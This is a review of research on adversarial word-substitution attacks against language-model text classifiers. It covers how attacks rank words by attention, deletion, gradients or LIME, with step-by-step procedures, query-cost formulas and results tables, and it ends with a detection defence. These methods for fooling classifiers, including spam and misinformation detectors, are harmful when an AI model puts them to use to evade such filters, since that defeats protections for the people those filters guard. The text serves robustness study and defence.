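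The effect of a wrong ranking depends on the attack. An attack that tries 50 substitutes for each word in ranked order needs 100 extra queries if a useful word is ranked third instead of first. An attack that changes only the top word fails in that case. Both do badly when attention is systematically misleading. In the classifiers that Pruthi and colleagues trained to hide their reliance on pronouns, a ranking by attention would put the pronouns at or near the bottom, so an attacker would try almost every other word first.

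## Attacks that choose words by attention

Most attention-guided attacks keep the greedy word replacement of TextFooler and change only how they rank the words. A typical attack has four steps:

1. Run a model once on the original text and compute an attention score for every word.
2. Take the word with the highest score and make one altered text for each permitted replacement.
3. Run the victim model on these texts, and stop if one of them gets a different label.
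4. Otherwise keep the replacement that lowers the original label's probability most, and move on to the next word.

The attack fails if it tries every word in the ranking, or reaches a limit on changes or queries, without changing the label. Attacks usually rank the words only once, although each replacement changes the attention weights.

### Where attention saves queries

Suppose a text has $W$ words with $T$ permitted replacements each, and the attack works through $k$ words before the label changes. With a ranking by deletion, it needs about

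$$W+1+kT$$

queries. An attention ranking removes the $W$ deletion runs, but the attack may then have to work through a different number of words, $k'$. It saves queries only if

$$(k'-k)\,T<W$$

In a 20-word review with 50 replacements per word, trying one extra word takes 50 queries, more than the 20 the attack saves. In a 215-word review, the attack can try four extra words and still use fewer queries overall.

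When TextFooler attacked BERT, ranking the words took roughly 20 of its 166 queries on short film reviews and 215 of its 1,134 on long ones. An equally good ranking that needed no queries would therefore have saved only about 12% and 19% of the queries, respectively. To save more, an attack needs a better ranking or has to test fewer replacements per word.

### Attention combined with trial replacements

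Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021), in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, tried to do both. Their attack has access to the victim's probabilities but not its parameters or training data, so the attention scores come from a surrogate model. For reviews, the surrogate is a hierarchical attention network like that of Yang and colleagues. They trained it on Yelp reviews to attack a classifier of long IMDB film reviews, and on IMDB reviews to attack a Yelp classifier. One pass through the surrogate gives every word $i$ a score $\alpha_i$ without querying the victim.

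The attack then estimates how much damage replacing each word could do. Testing every synonym of every word would take too many queries, so it groups similar variants and tests one from each group. It first replaces word $i$ with each of its synonyms, discards the texts that violate the constraints, and converts the rest into vectors with a sentence encoder, a network that gives sentences with similar meanings similar vectors.

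The grouping uses locality-sensitive hashing, a technique that gives nearby vectors the same short code with high probability. The attack draws a random vector $r$ and assigns each text vector $u$ one bit:

$$h_r(u)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }r\cdot u\ge0\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Each bit records which side of a plane perpendicular to a random vector the text's vector lies on. Five random vectors give a five-bit code such as 10110, and texts with the same code form a group, so a word has at most 32 groups. If the angle between two text vectors is $\theta$, they get the same code with probability $(1-\theta/\pi)^5$, which is 75% for an angle of 10° and 3% for a right angle.

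The attack repeats the hashing 15 times with new random vectors and keeps only the round with the fewest groups. Similar texts can still land in different groups in that round, which adds queries. Maheshwary and colleagues cite a bound to show that this is very unlikely, but the bound gives the probability that two texts get different codes in all 15 rounds, not in the one the attack keeps.

From each group the attack picks one text at random and runs the victim on it. If $F_Y(X)$ is the probability of the original label and $X^*_{ik}$ is the text picked from group $k$ for word $i$, the final score is

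$$\text{score}_i=\alpha_i\cdot P_i,\qquad P_i=\max_k\big[F_Y(X)-F_Y(X^*_{ik})\big]$$

In the earlier invented review, the best synonym for "superb" lowered the probability by 0.02, and the best synonym for "film" lowered it by 0.35. If the attack samples both synonyms, "superb" ranks first only if its attention score is more than 17.5 times that of "film". The attention score therefore determines the order mainly between words whose trial replacements lower the probability by similar amounts, unless the scores are very unequal.

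After the ranking, the attack replaces words in ranked order and tests every permitted synonym of each, without grouping. This is practical because the attack usually changes only a few words.

Maheshwary and colleagues expect texts in the same group to affect the victim almost equally because their meanings are similar, an assumption that adversarial examples call into question. If only one of a group's four variants would flip the label, the random pick misses it three times out of four. The attack can still find that variant later, but only if the word ranks high enough for the attack to reach it.

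### Results and what produced the savings

Maheshwary and colleagues compared their attack with four others, each time using the other attack's replacements and constraints, so the figures for their attack differ between the rows below. All figures are for BERT on long film reviews. Particle swarm and the genetic algorithm search by improving a population of altered texts, without ranking the words first.

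| Compared attack | Its queries | Attention-guided queries | Its success rate | Attention-guided success rate | Its perturbation rate | Attention-guided perturbation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle swarm | 81,350.6 | 737.0 | 99.0% | 97.4% | 4.5% | 4.2% |
| Genetic algorithm | 7,944.8 | 378.6 | 66.3% | 71.1% | 6.5% | 6.7% |
| PWWS | 1,583.9 | 562.9 | 97.5% | 96.4% | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| TextFooler | 1,130.4 | 750.0 | 98.8% | 98.4% | 9.0% | 6.9% |

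The paper reports a 75% reduction in queries, averaged over all comparisons. The two population searches raise that average a lot. In the table, the reduction is over 95% against them, 64% against PWWS and 34% against TextFooler. The attention-guided attack saves few queries on very short texts. On sentence pairs averaging 10 words, it needed 100 queries and TextFooler needed 113.

Attention alone can't explain most of the reduction in queries compared with PWWS. PWWS masks each word once, which takes only about 215 of its 1,584 queries on an average review. Most of the rest are for testing synonyms, and the hashing reduces the number of these. The attention-guided attack also changed more words, about 16 in an average review compared with 11 for PWWS.

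The attention-guided attack used about 380 fewer queries than TextFooler, even though it uses some to test replacements. That saving is larger than the number of queries TextFooler's whole ranking stage takes. The attack also changed fewer words, so its ranking seems to have been better. But its ranking also uses the victim model's response to actual replacements, which TextFooler's deletion score does not.

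A low query count is most useful when a service limits access. In a test using PWWS's synonyms and a limit of 1,000 queries per text, the attack produced at least 200 more adversarial examples from 500 long film reviews than the best competing method.

These synonyms are not always good. People who read a sample of the altered film reviews gave 94% of them the original label and rated their similarity to the originals 0.92 out of 1. Yet one successful attack changed the description of a pub from "gathering spot" to "assembly stain". That search space required only that a replacement be the same part of speech.

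As a control, Maheshwary and colleagues replaced words in random order, which lowered the attack's success rate on long film reviews from 96.4% to 90.5%.

### What a surrogate's attention can and can't show

The success of this attack is not evidence that a classifier's own attention weights reveal what it relies on, because the surrogate produces the same weights for a given review whether the victim is BERT or another model. One victim was a recurrent network with no attention layer, and the attack, using PWWS's synonyms, flipped 100% of its labels on long film reviews.

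The result instead depends on the two models relying on similar words. That is plausible for sentiment, because restaurant and film reviews use many of the same words to praise and complain. Adversarial examples also carry over between models to some extent. On long film reviews, examples that Maheshwary and colleagues made against BERT lowered the recurrent network's accuracy from 90.9% to 72.9%, and examples made against the recurrent network lowered BERT's from 88.0% to 67.7%.

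A surrogate is less useful when the victim has learned an accidental pattern, such as the link between "posting" and atheism that Ribeiro and colleagues found. A surrogate trained on other messages would be unlikely to give "posting" much attention, so its ranking would probably miss one of the victim's weakest points. If the surrogate is a recurrent network with attention pooling, its attention weights may not even identify the words that drive its own predictions.

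An earlier paper, *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model* (2019), also uses another model's attention scores. It trains a network to rewrite a text step by step. At each step, the network combines the attention scores of a substitute model with its own state to decide whether to change anything, then outputs a word or character. The substitute's training data does not overlap with the victim's.

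Liu, Lee and Cai (2021), in *An Attention Score Based Attacker for Black-box NLP Classifier*, ranked words by a surrogate model's attention, without trial replacements. The surrogate was a two-layer recurrent network with attention pooling, trained on the same collection of IMDB reviews as the victim models. Sharing this data makes it easier for the surrogate to learn the victims' vocabulary but assumes that an attacker has the data. The attack replaces each of the most attended words with whichever of its nearest neighbours in a space of word vectors raises the victim's loss most.

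One victim was a gated recurrent unit (GRU) network, a type of recurrent network, and the other was a convolutional network, which looks for short patterns of words. Neither used attention. Their accuracy fell as follows:

| Words replaced | Accuracy of the GRU | Accuracy of the convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.12% | 80.74% |
| 5 | 81.86% | 71.75% |
| 10 | 78.26% | 67.55% |
| 15 | 75.53% | 65.01% |

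If the texts misclassified before the attack stayed misclassified, these figures imply success rates of about 13% and 19%. That is low for 15 replacements, or about 7% of an average long film review. The attack by Maheshwary and colleagues, using PWWS's synonyms, changed every label predicted by the recurrent model it targeted after replacing 1.9% of the words. The targeted models and the permitted replacements differ, so the ranking is only one possible reason for the gap.

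Liu and colleagues point out that the first few replacements lowered accuracy most, and conclude that the words chosen by attention contribute most to the classifier's predictions. But replacing words in a random order could produce a similar pattern, because texts that the classifier is unsure about tend to flip early whatever the order. The study had no random-word control, so its results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

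### Attacks that read the victim's own attention

With white-box access, an attacker can use the attention weights of the classifier under attack. Waghela, Sen and Rakshit (2024), in *Saliency Attention and Semantic Similarity-Driven Adversarial Perturbation*, did this in an attack that they call SASSP. They average each word's attention weight over all layers and heads to get $a_i$, compute the gradient score $s_i$, and add the two:

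$$c_i=\alpha s_i+\beta a_i$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights the attacker chooses. The attack selects every word whose combined score is at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the highest score. A masked language model, which predicts missing words from their context, then suggests replacements.

How much attention contributes depends on $\alpha$ and $\beta$, because the two scores have different scales. Suppose two words have gradient scores of 0.40 and 0.30 and attention scores of 0.01 and 0.05. With both weights set to 1, the totals are 0.41 and 0.35, so the first word ranks higher because of its gradient score. The second word ranks higher only if $\beta$ is more than 2.5 times $\alpha$. Waghela and colleagues recommend tuning the weights on separate data.

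The SASSP paper compares its attack with CLARE, an earlier attack that also uses a masked language model and, according to the paper, selects words by gradient alone. The comparison used 1,000 texts from each of four datasets, and the victim model was a smaller version of RoBERTa.

| Texts | Success rate, CLARE | Success rate, SASSP | Perturbation rate, CLARE | Perturbation rate, SASSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
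| Yelp reviews | 79.7% | 82.6% | 10.3% | 8.7% |
| News items | 79.1% | 83.4% | 6.1% | 3.4% |
| Sentence pairs | 88.1% | 93.6% | 7.5% | 3.3% |
| Questions and possible answers | 83.8% | 93.2% | 11.8% | 5.8% |

SASSP did better on every dataset, but it differs from CLARE in more than the attention term. It also selects words with a threshold instead of taking a fixed number, and it adds a paraphrase detector to the similarity checks. Stricter checks would normally lower the success rate, so the new word selection probably helped. Waghela and colleagues didn't test a version with the same threshold and checks but no attention, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from attention. They also didn't test choosing words at random.

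Chiuseni, Bahizire and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection*, tested classifiers that detect phishing in text messages, using the classifiers' own attention weights. They trained two multilingual transformers, mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, on English and Swahili messages. Only 356 of the 27,037 messages in the full collection were malicious, and about 71 of those were in the test set.

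They averaged the last layer's attention over its heads to score each token, and then perturbed the top 3, 6 or 10 tokens. This procedure has no search: it changes all the selected tokens, whatever the victim's response. They measured the relative loss in F1:

$$\frac{F1_{\text{clean}}-F1_{\text{altered}}}{F1_{\text{clean}}}$$

In preliminary tests, changes that did not target particular tokens caused a loss below 0.03. When tokens were chosen by attention, the loss depended strongly on how many were changed. It ranged from 0.002 to 0.050 for three tokens, from 0.020 to 0.186 for six, and from 0.027 to 0.351 for ten, depending on the classifier and the kind of change.

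Chiuseni and colleagues take the difference between targeted and untargeted changes as a sign that untargeted changes underestimate how fragile transformers are. But perturbing the three most attended tokens did little more damage than the untargeted changes, and ten tokens can be a large part of a text message. The larger losses may therefore come from changing more of the message rather than from choosing the right tokens. Perturbing the same number of random tokens in the same way would test this, but the researchers leave that comparison to future work. The test set also has so few malicious messages that small differences between conditions amount to only a few messages.

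The formulas for SASSP and for this study do not specify whether a token's weight is the attention it receives from the classification token, all tokens, or some other selection, so the rankings are hard to reproduce.

### Rankings learned by a selector network

An attacker can also get a ranking without querying the victim by training a model specifically to select words. Hossam, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Explain2Attack*, trained two networks together on a substitute dataset. One network, the selector, picks $k$ words from a text, and the other has to predict the text's label from these words alone. Training aims to maximise the mutual information between the selected words $X_S$ and the label $Y$, which measures how much the words reduce uncertainty about the label:

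$$\max_{\mathcal E} I(X_S;Y)\quad\text{such that}\quad S\sim\mathcal E(X),\ |S|=k$$

Here $\mathcal E$ is the selector. After training, the attacker discards the second network and uses the selector's raw scores as the word importance ranking. The rest of the attack is the same as TextFooler's, so comparing the two attacks mostly compares their rankings.

| Victim and texts | Queries, TextFooler | Queries, Explain2Attack | Words changed, TextFooler | Words changed, Explain2Attack |
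|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, long film reviews | 980.5 | 873.5 | 18.7 | 22.0 |
| BERT, short film reviews | 181.6 | 184.1 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Convolutional network, long film reviews | 444.0 | 404.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Recurrent network, long film reviews | 500.2 | 440.5 | 7.6 | 11.3 |

The two attacks lowered accuracy by almost the same amount. On long reviews, Explain2Attack avoided about 215 deletion queries per text, but its total fell by only 40 to 107 queries because it had to change more words. On short reviews against BERT, the extra replacements left no net saving. An attack that used only a surrogate's attention scores would face the same trade-off.

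Hossam and colleagues also report queries per changed word, which fell from 52.5 to 39.7 for BERT on long reviews. This is a misleading measure of efficiency because it improves when a poor ranking forces the attack to change more words. They also tried several substitute datasets and reported the best one for each victim, which an attacker would not know in advance.

In a follow-up paper, *Improved and Efficient Text Adversarial Attacks Using Target Information* (2021), Hossam, Le and colleagues trained the selector to imitate the victim, using the victim's probabilities on the substitute texts as training targets instead of the dataset's labels. The average number of queries fell in three of four experiments. On long film reviews, it fell from 402.5 to 345.6 against the convolutional network but rose from 440.2 to 652.7 against the recurrent network.

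Those averages exclude the queries needed to train the selector. One of the successful experiments saved 33 queries per text and used IMDB, which has 25,000 training reviews, as the substitute dataset. If the attacker queries the victim once per review, it takes about 765 attacks to save as many queries as the training used. Neither study of Explain2Attack compared its ranking with a random one.

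### Rankings from LIME when only the label is visible

In the label-only setting, deletion scores are nearly useless, because deleting a single word rarely changes the label and almost every word scores zero. *LimeAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) instead uses LIME, fitting its linear model to the victim's labels for randomly masked texts. Masking several words at once flips the label more often, so the model's coefficients can distinguish between words that have the same deletion score.

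Each token requires one masked text, so ranking the words in a short film review of average length takes 18 queries. The search then replaces words in ranked order. Since it can't measure which replacement lowers the probability most, it keeps some altered texts that are very similar to the original, some that are very different, and some chosen at random.

Zhu and colleagues allowed 100 queries per text and counted an attack as successful only if it changed less than 10% of the words. Against BERT, LimeAttack flipped 29.2% of the labels on short film reviews, compared with 27.0% for the best of four other label-only attacks. In a control with a limit of 1,000 queries, choosing words at random lowered the success rate from 39.3% to 30.1% on the short reviews and from 36.5% to 32.1% on a second set of film reviews.

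LIME's advantage seems limited to this setting. Zhu and colleagues found that LIME was not significantly better than deletion when the victim returned probabilities. LIME also needs many queries for long texts. At one query per token, an average Yahoo Answers question, which has 151 words, would exceed the 100-query limit. Getting attention scores from a surrogate takes no victim queries, whatever the text's length, and doesn't require probabilities. The full method of Maheshwary and colleagues does require probabilities, because it multiplies attention by a fall in probability.

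Recent attacks on text classifiers still use these other rankings. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) ranks words by LIME or by how much the correct label's score falls when a word is masked. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) tests ways to select words with fewer queries, against six models including DeBERTa and Llama 3.

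### Perturbing the attention instead of the text

Some attacks use attention to find the replacement word rather than to choose which word to replace. *Adversarial Lens* (2025) picks a position in the text and takes a plausible alternative token for that position from an intermediate attention layer of a model. In one version, the model also rewrites everything after the new token.

Liong, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Vulnerability of Self-Attention*, changed the attention matrices inside BERT rather than the text. Their method, HackAttend, blocks individual cells, so that one position can no longer attend to another in a given head. It ranks the layers by how much masking all heads in a layer worsens the prediction, then ranks the heads within a layer in the same way. In each selected head it blocks the 1% of cells with the largest gradients, moving from head to head until the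 prediction changes.

In one example, BERT classified "A wildly inconsistent emotional experience" as negative. After HackAttend blocked attention between "a" and "emotional", the label became positive, although the input still contained every word.

The control in this experiment selected layers, heads and cells at random. The table gives the share of correct predictions that each method changed.

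| Task | HackAttend | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about dialogues | 98.9% | 61.7% |
| Choosing the most sensible continuation | 99.9% | 88.4% |
| Logical reasoning | 100% | 77.9% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 27.4% | 0.6% |

The first three tasks are multiple-choice tests, and random blocking alone changed most of BERT's correct answers on them. On sentiment, the only ordinary text classification task of the four, HackAttend failed on most texts. Liong and colleagues suggest that sentiment depends mainly on a few keywords, so a classifier needs less information from the rest of the sentence. Blocking a cell also leaves the residual connection intact, so each word's own vector can still pass through.

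These success rates don't measure how often replacing a word would work. Someone who can only submit texts can't block cells, and replacing a word changes its vector as well as the attention it receives. Liong and colleagues present HackAttend as a way to study models rather than as a practical attack. In their tests on the logical reasoning task, ranking cells by attention weight and ranking them by gradient both reached 100% success, but the attention ranking needed 22.8 queries on average and the gradient ranking needed 7.3.

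## How attention compares with other ways of choosing words

Attention-guided attacks often succeed, but a high success rate doesn't show that attention picked good words. An attack with loose limits on replacements can flip many labels regardless of the order in which it changes words. To show that the ranking helped, an experimenter has to run the same attack with a different ranking and compare the results.

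### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A comparison between attention and another way of choosing words should use the same victim model, texts, search space and query budget, so that only the order in which words are perturbed differs. Yoo and colleagues observe that researchers who propose a new search method often change the permitted replacements or constraints at the same time, so readers can't tell which change raised the success rate. In the worst case they describe, researchers declared their search better than a genetic algorithm after leaving out the constraints that preserve meaning.

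A fair comparison also keeps the rest of the attack the same, including how many replacements it tries for each word and how many words it may change. If an attack may change every word, it will eventually reach them all whatever the ranking, so a better ranking mainly reduces the number of changed words and queries. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* compares rankings in attacks on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with the same synonyms and no limit on the number of changes. On long film reviews, ranking words by deletion flipped 99% of the labels. A shortcut that repeatedly halves the text and keeps the half whose removal does more damage flipped 98%, but it changed 9% of the words instead of 7% and needed 484 queries instead of 425.

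Yoo et al. and Maheshwary et al. both exclude very common words such as "the" from their attacks. Random order is a stronger baseline with this filter, since it chooses only among words with some content. The filter also hides a typical fault of raw attention weights, which can be large for words that contribute little.

Yoo and colleagues' average query counts cover only successful attacks, which can make comparisons between rankings misleading. A ranking that also succeeds on difficult texts can appear to need more queries than one that fails on them. When they counted changed words, Yoo and colleagues avoided this problem by using only texts that every method had attacked successfully.

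Roth and colleagues list attention alongside gradients as a way to rank words, and note that it works only if the victim has an attention mechanism. The best method to compare attention with depends on what the attacker can access. Using the victim's own attention requires white-box access, so the natural comparison is with gradient scores. If the attention comes from a surrogate, it is better compared with deletion, since neither method needs the victim's parameters.

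### Replacing a single word

Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models*, compared attention with another way of ranking words. They replaced only one word per attack, so an attack couldn't make up for a poor choice by moving on to the next word. They attacked BERT and a recurrent network, a long short-term memory network (LSTM) with an attention layer on top. They used 100 Yelp reviews that all their models had classified correctly, and an entailment task, in which a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

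The attacks chose the word with the highest attention, the word with the lowest attention, or the word that changed the output most when replaced by a blank. The last rule, which Hsieh and colleagues call greedy selection, is a form of the masking score. Each attack then tried random words from the vocabulary in that position until the label changed. For BERT, the attention scores were the first layer's weights, averaged over its 12 heads.

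| Word replaced | LSTM, reviews | BERT, reviews | LSTM, entailment | BERT, entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most attended | 62% | 17% | 78% | 54% |
| Least attended | 16% | 11% | 57% | 53% |
| Greedily selected | 79% | 52% | 95% | 75% |
| Random word, one random replacement | 1.1% | 0.8% | 17.8% | 9.2% |

Attention was a useful guide on the LSTM, where replacing the most attended word flipped almost four times as many reviews as replacing the least attended one, and almost four fifths as many as greedy selection. On BERT, replacing the most attended word flipped only a third as many reviews as greedy selection. The gap between the most and least attended words was six reviews out of 100, which could be chance. On entailment, the gap was one percentage point. In a variant that chose replacements to keep the sentence's vector close to the original, the least attended word did better, at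 52% compared with 51% for the most attended.

The random baseline in the last row makes attention look much better than it is. Each random trial draws one word and one replacement, and the baseline is the average success rate over many trials, whereas the other attacks keep trying replacements in the same position. Suppose one vocabulary word in 1,000 would flip the label at some position. A single draw would succeed 0.1% of the time, but an attack that tries 10,000 words would almost certainly succeed. Most of the difference between 0.8% and 17% could therefore come from the repeated attempts.

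The attack on the least attended word is a better control because it makes the same repeated attempts and differs only in the position it chooses, but the least attended word may be unusual in other ways. Repeatedly trying replacements for a randomly chosen word would be a better control, but Hsieh and colleagues didn't test this.

The difference between the two victims fits the evidence on whether attention explains a model's predictions. The LSTM's attention layer comes directly before its output layer, whereas eleven more layers follow the BERT layer that supplied the scores. BERT's pretraining on large amounts of general text doesn't seem to cause the difference. A three-layer version without pretraining gave 35% for the most attended word, close to the 32% for the least attended and below the 53% for greedy selection.

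Hsieh and colleagues also chose words using the attention weights in BERT's last layer, the one closest to the output. Replacing the word with the most attention changed the predicted label in under 10% of reviews, no better than replacing the word with the least attention in the first layer. They don't explain why. One possible reason is that the earlier layers have already mixed information between positions.

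In one of their examples, attention and greedy selection chose different words. For "I truly enjoyed my visit here", the LSTM gave "enjoyed" an attention weight of 0.53, but the greedy attack flipped the label by changing "my" to "cello". BERT attended most to "truly", but the greedy attack flipped its label by changing "enjoyed" to "jammed".

These success rates include some changes that alter the meaning. Without constraints, an attack can turn "a good restaurant" into "a bad restaurant", and the classifier's new label is then correct. When people judged the altered reviews from greedy attacks on BERT, 64.6% of their answers matched the original label without the similarity constraint and 68.8% with it. For the constrained attack on the LSTM, 52.1% matched, about what guessing would give. Greedy selection may benefit most from such changes because it tends to pick the words that carry the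 sentiment. Hsieh and colleagues didn't collect ratings for the attention-guided attacks, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

### Replacing words until the label changes

Maheshwary and colleagues tested attention in an attack that is allowed to change many words. Their full method multiplies attention scores from a surrogate model by the damage that a sample of trial replacements causes. It uses hashing to choose the sample. They tested what each part contributes by removing one or both while keeping the same synonyms. The results below are for BERT on long film reviews.

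| Ranking | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 90.5% | 13.3% | 507.9 |
| Attention alone | 94.0% | 9.3% | 851.3 |
| Hashing alone | 95.3% | 8.0% | 694.9 |
| Both | 96.4% | 7.5% | 562.9 |

Attention was clearly better than random order. In a review of average length, the attack changed about 20 words instead of 29. Its success rate was 3.5 percentage points higher, with similar gains on Yelp reviews (3.7) and entailment (3.6). This is good evidence that a surrogate's attention helps identify which words to change, even though the surrogate learned from different reviews.

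Attention helped less when the ranking already used trial replacements. Adding it raised the success rate by 1.1 percentage points on film reviews, 2.4 on Yelp and 0.8 on entailment. Each dataset had 1,000 texts, so one point is about ten texts.

The attack needed 68% more queries with attention than in random order, which is harder to explain. Attention needs no queries to rank the words, and the attack changed fewer words, so it should have needed fewer queries. Queries also rose on Yelp, from 305.9 to 550.0, and doubled on entailment. Maheshwary and colleagues say that hashing saves queries by eliminating near-duplicate replacements, but neither version uses hashing, so this doesn't explain the increase.

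Harder texts can't explain the whole increase in queries. Attention flipped 3.5 more reviews per hundred than random order did. If the other reviews took the same number of queries under both rankings, each additional success would have needed about 9,700 queries. PWWS, which tests every synonym of every word, averaged only 1,584 queries in this search space. Attended words might have more synonyms to test, but to explain the increase, the number of queries per changed word would have to rise from about 18 to 43. Unless the increase can be explained, these results support using attention to change fewer words, but not to save queries.

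The ablation also doesn't compare attention with deletion or gradients. PWWS is a rough comparison because it attacked the same model with the same synonyms. It changed 5.2% of the words, compared with 9.3% for attention alone, but used almost twice as many queries.

Li, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Deceiving Question-Answering Models*, found further evidence that adding attention scores can improve another way of ranking words. Their attack gives each word in a passage two scores. One is the attention it receives, averaged over all layers and heads of the T5 transformer, and the other is how much removing the word lowers the log-probability of the answer. The attack normalises both sets of scores and adds them. The combined ranking did more damage than either ranking alone, however many top-ranked words the attack targeted. This was true both on a dataset of yes/no questions, which is a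 classification task, and on one whose answers are stretches of text from the passage.

The combination puts the words in a better order, which matters most to an attacker who can change only a few of them. It doesn't save queries, because the attack still has to remove each word once. The test had no random control, so it doesn't show how well attention works by itself.

### How much any ranking can add

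Attention can't help much in an attack where the order in which words are replaced hardly matters. Yoo and colleagues measured the effect of this order by comparing deletion, gradient and random rankings in the same greedy attack, but they did not test attention. Their three search spaces took replacements from HowNet (a database that describes words by their basic units of meaning), WordNet (a database of synonyms), or the nearest neighbours in a space of word vectors. The results below are for BERT on Yelp reviews.

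| Source of replacements | Ranking | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HowNet | Deletion | 91.9% | 5.1% | 364 |
| HowNet | Gradient | 77.6% | 5.6% | 189 |
| HowNet | Random | 72.3% | 7.5% | 279 |
| WordNet | Deletion | 54.3% | 9.4% | 238 |
| WordNet | Gradient | 53.7% | 9.1% | 94 |
| WordNet | Random | 53.9% | 11.2% | 118 |
| Word vectors | Deletion | 33.7% | 6.9% | 189 |
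| Word vectors | Gradient | 33.2% | 6.2% | 55 |
| Word vectors | Random | 29.9% | 8.2% | 61 |

Ranking words by deletion raised the success rate by almost 20 points with HowNet but made practically no difference with WordNet. The full benchmark has 15 such comparisons, covering two victim models and three tasks. The median gain over random order was only 1.7 points, and the largest gain on each task and model came with HowNet. We can therefore learn little about a ranking from a single success rate unless we know how much room the search space leaves for improvement.

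The effect on the number of changed words was more consistent. Random order changed more words than deletion in all 15 comparisons, even where the success rates were almost equal. Maheshwary and colleagues found the same pattern for attention, which raised the success rate slightly and reduced the number of changed words by more.

The order in which an attack changes words can affect its success even with unlimited queries, because some constraints apply to the text as a whole. Each change makes the text less similar to the original, so an attack that begins with unhelpful words may use up the permitted difference before it reaches a word that would flip the label. This could explain why order matters more in some search spaces than in others, although Yoo and colleagues didn't test it.

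Gradients are not always a strong baseline either. On entailment with HowNet replacements, the gradient ranking flipped 68.4% of BERT's labels, compared with 82.6% for random order and 84.8% for deletion. But gradients take much less computation than deletion. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) reports that switching TextFooler from deletion to gradients made it about twice as fast.

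Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) argue in *Don't Search for a Search Method* that such benchmarks are poor tests of search methods. They examined Yoo and colleagues' word-vector search space, where a replacement must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the original word. Words in this vocabulary have an average of 0.72 neighbours that similar. Those with at least one such neighbour have 2.63 on average, which implies that only about 27% of the vocabulary has any. A high attention score doesn't help an attacker if the word has no permitted replacement, and the other constraints rule out still more replacements.

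Berger and colleagues then tried simple rules that visit the words in random order. These rules pick a permitted replacement at random or take the one farthest from the original word, without testing every option. A stronger version makes repeated passes over the text and samples new replacements, so it can change a word more than once. The table gives success rates against BERT on short film reviews. The loose constraints lower the similarity thresholds from 0.9 to 0.7, and the last column allows any of a word's 50 nearest neighbours.

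| Attack | Strict constraints | Loose constraints | No constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion order, best replacement | 17.0% | 78.8% | 99.8% |
| Random order, best replacement | 16.8% | 76.7% | 99.6% |
| Random order, farthest replacement | 12.3% | 36.1% | 78.3% |
| Random order, random replacement | 11.5% | 33.6% | 68.3% |
| Repeated random sampling | 17.3% | 63.9% | 98.7% |

Under the strict constraints, picking a random replacement succeeded two thirds as often as the full deletion-ranked attack, with 5 queries instead of 30. Berger and colleagues conclude that the constraints are too strict and the victim models too easy to fool for meaningful research on search methods. Without constraints, repeated sampling needed only about 16 queries to almost match the best methods, but it changed 37.5% of the words, so many of the altered texts would probably not pass for the originals.

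The results with loose constraints don't support the claim that simple rules suffice, because testing all the replacements for each word succeeded more than twice as often as picking one at random. But the order in which the attacks replaced words still hardly mattered. Ranking words by deletion gained only 2.1 points over random order when both attacks chose the best replacement. An attention ranking would have had little chance to show an advantage in any of these three settings.

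These results don't show that ranking words is useless in general, because Berger and colleagues didn't test HowNet, with which Yoo and colleagues found much larger differences. Ranking also matters more when the attacker can make only a few queries. Liang and colleagues attacked an LSTM that returned only labels, with a limit of 100 queries per text. When they chose the words to change at random instead of using their attack's selection method, the success rate fell from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp reviews and from 50.6% to 46% on short film reviews.

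Ranking words by deletion does worse when the query limit is very low, because it uses one query on every word before it tries a replacement. Yoo and colleagues found that gradient and random rankings led at the lowest limits for this reason, but deletion beat random order at all higher ones. An attention ranking should have the same advantage at very low limits.

### Finding words that an attack has changed

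The most extensive comparison of attention with gradients on recent transformers comes from Tuck and Verma's paper on Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS), a defence that detects adversarial texts. The paper was accepted for the AAAI conference in 2026. GPS ranks the words of a text, masks the top 20 one at a time, and measures how far each masking moves the text's vector (the average of the final hidden states). A small recurrent network then uses the word scores and these distances to classify the text as altered or unaltered.

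The rankings come from random choice, attention rollout, Grad-SAM or gradients. Tuck and Verma tested them on three datasets, with RoBERTa and a newer transformer, DeBERTa, as the victim models. The altered texts came from TextFooler and BERT-Attack, which replace words, and DeepWordBug, which misspells them. Half of the test texts were unaltered, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. The last two columns of the table are averages calculated from the reported accuracies.

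| Ranking | Yelp, RoBERTa, TextFooler | Word replacement, 12 settings | Misspelling, 6 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.774 | 0.746 | 0.834 |
| Rollout | 0.783 | 0.759 | 0.854 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.860 | 0.823 | 0.893 |
| Gradient | 0.899 | 0.863 | 0.929 |

Rollout was barely better than random choice at selecting which words to replace. Its largest gain in any setting was 3.2 percentage points, and in one setting it did slightly worse. Gradients did better than rollout in all 12 settings, and Grad-SAM, which multiplies attention by its gradient, came between the two. Rollout also had no real speed advantage over gradients, since their computing times differed by at most a few thousandths of a second per text.

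However, detection accuracy measures the quality of a ranking only indirectly. The detector achieved 0.774 even with randomly chosen words, because masking moves the vectors of adversarial texts further than those of unaltered texts, whichever words it removes. The detector also receives the word scores as input. An attack usually stops as soon as the label changes, which often leaves the classifier unsure of the new label. The gradient of the loss is then larger, so the size of the gradient scores could reveal an altered text even if the scores ranked the words badly. Random scores cannot reveal it this way, because they are 1 for every selected word.

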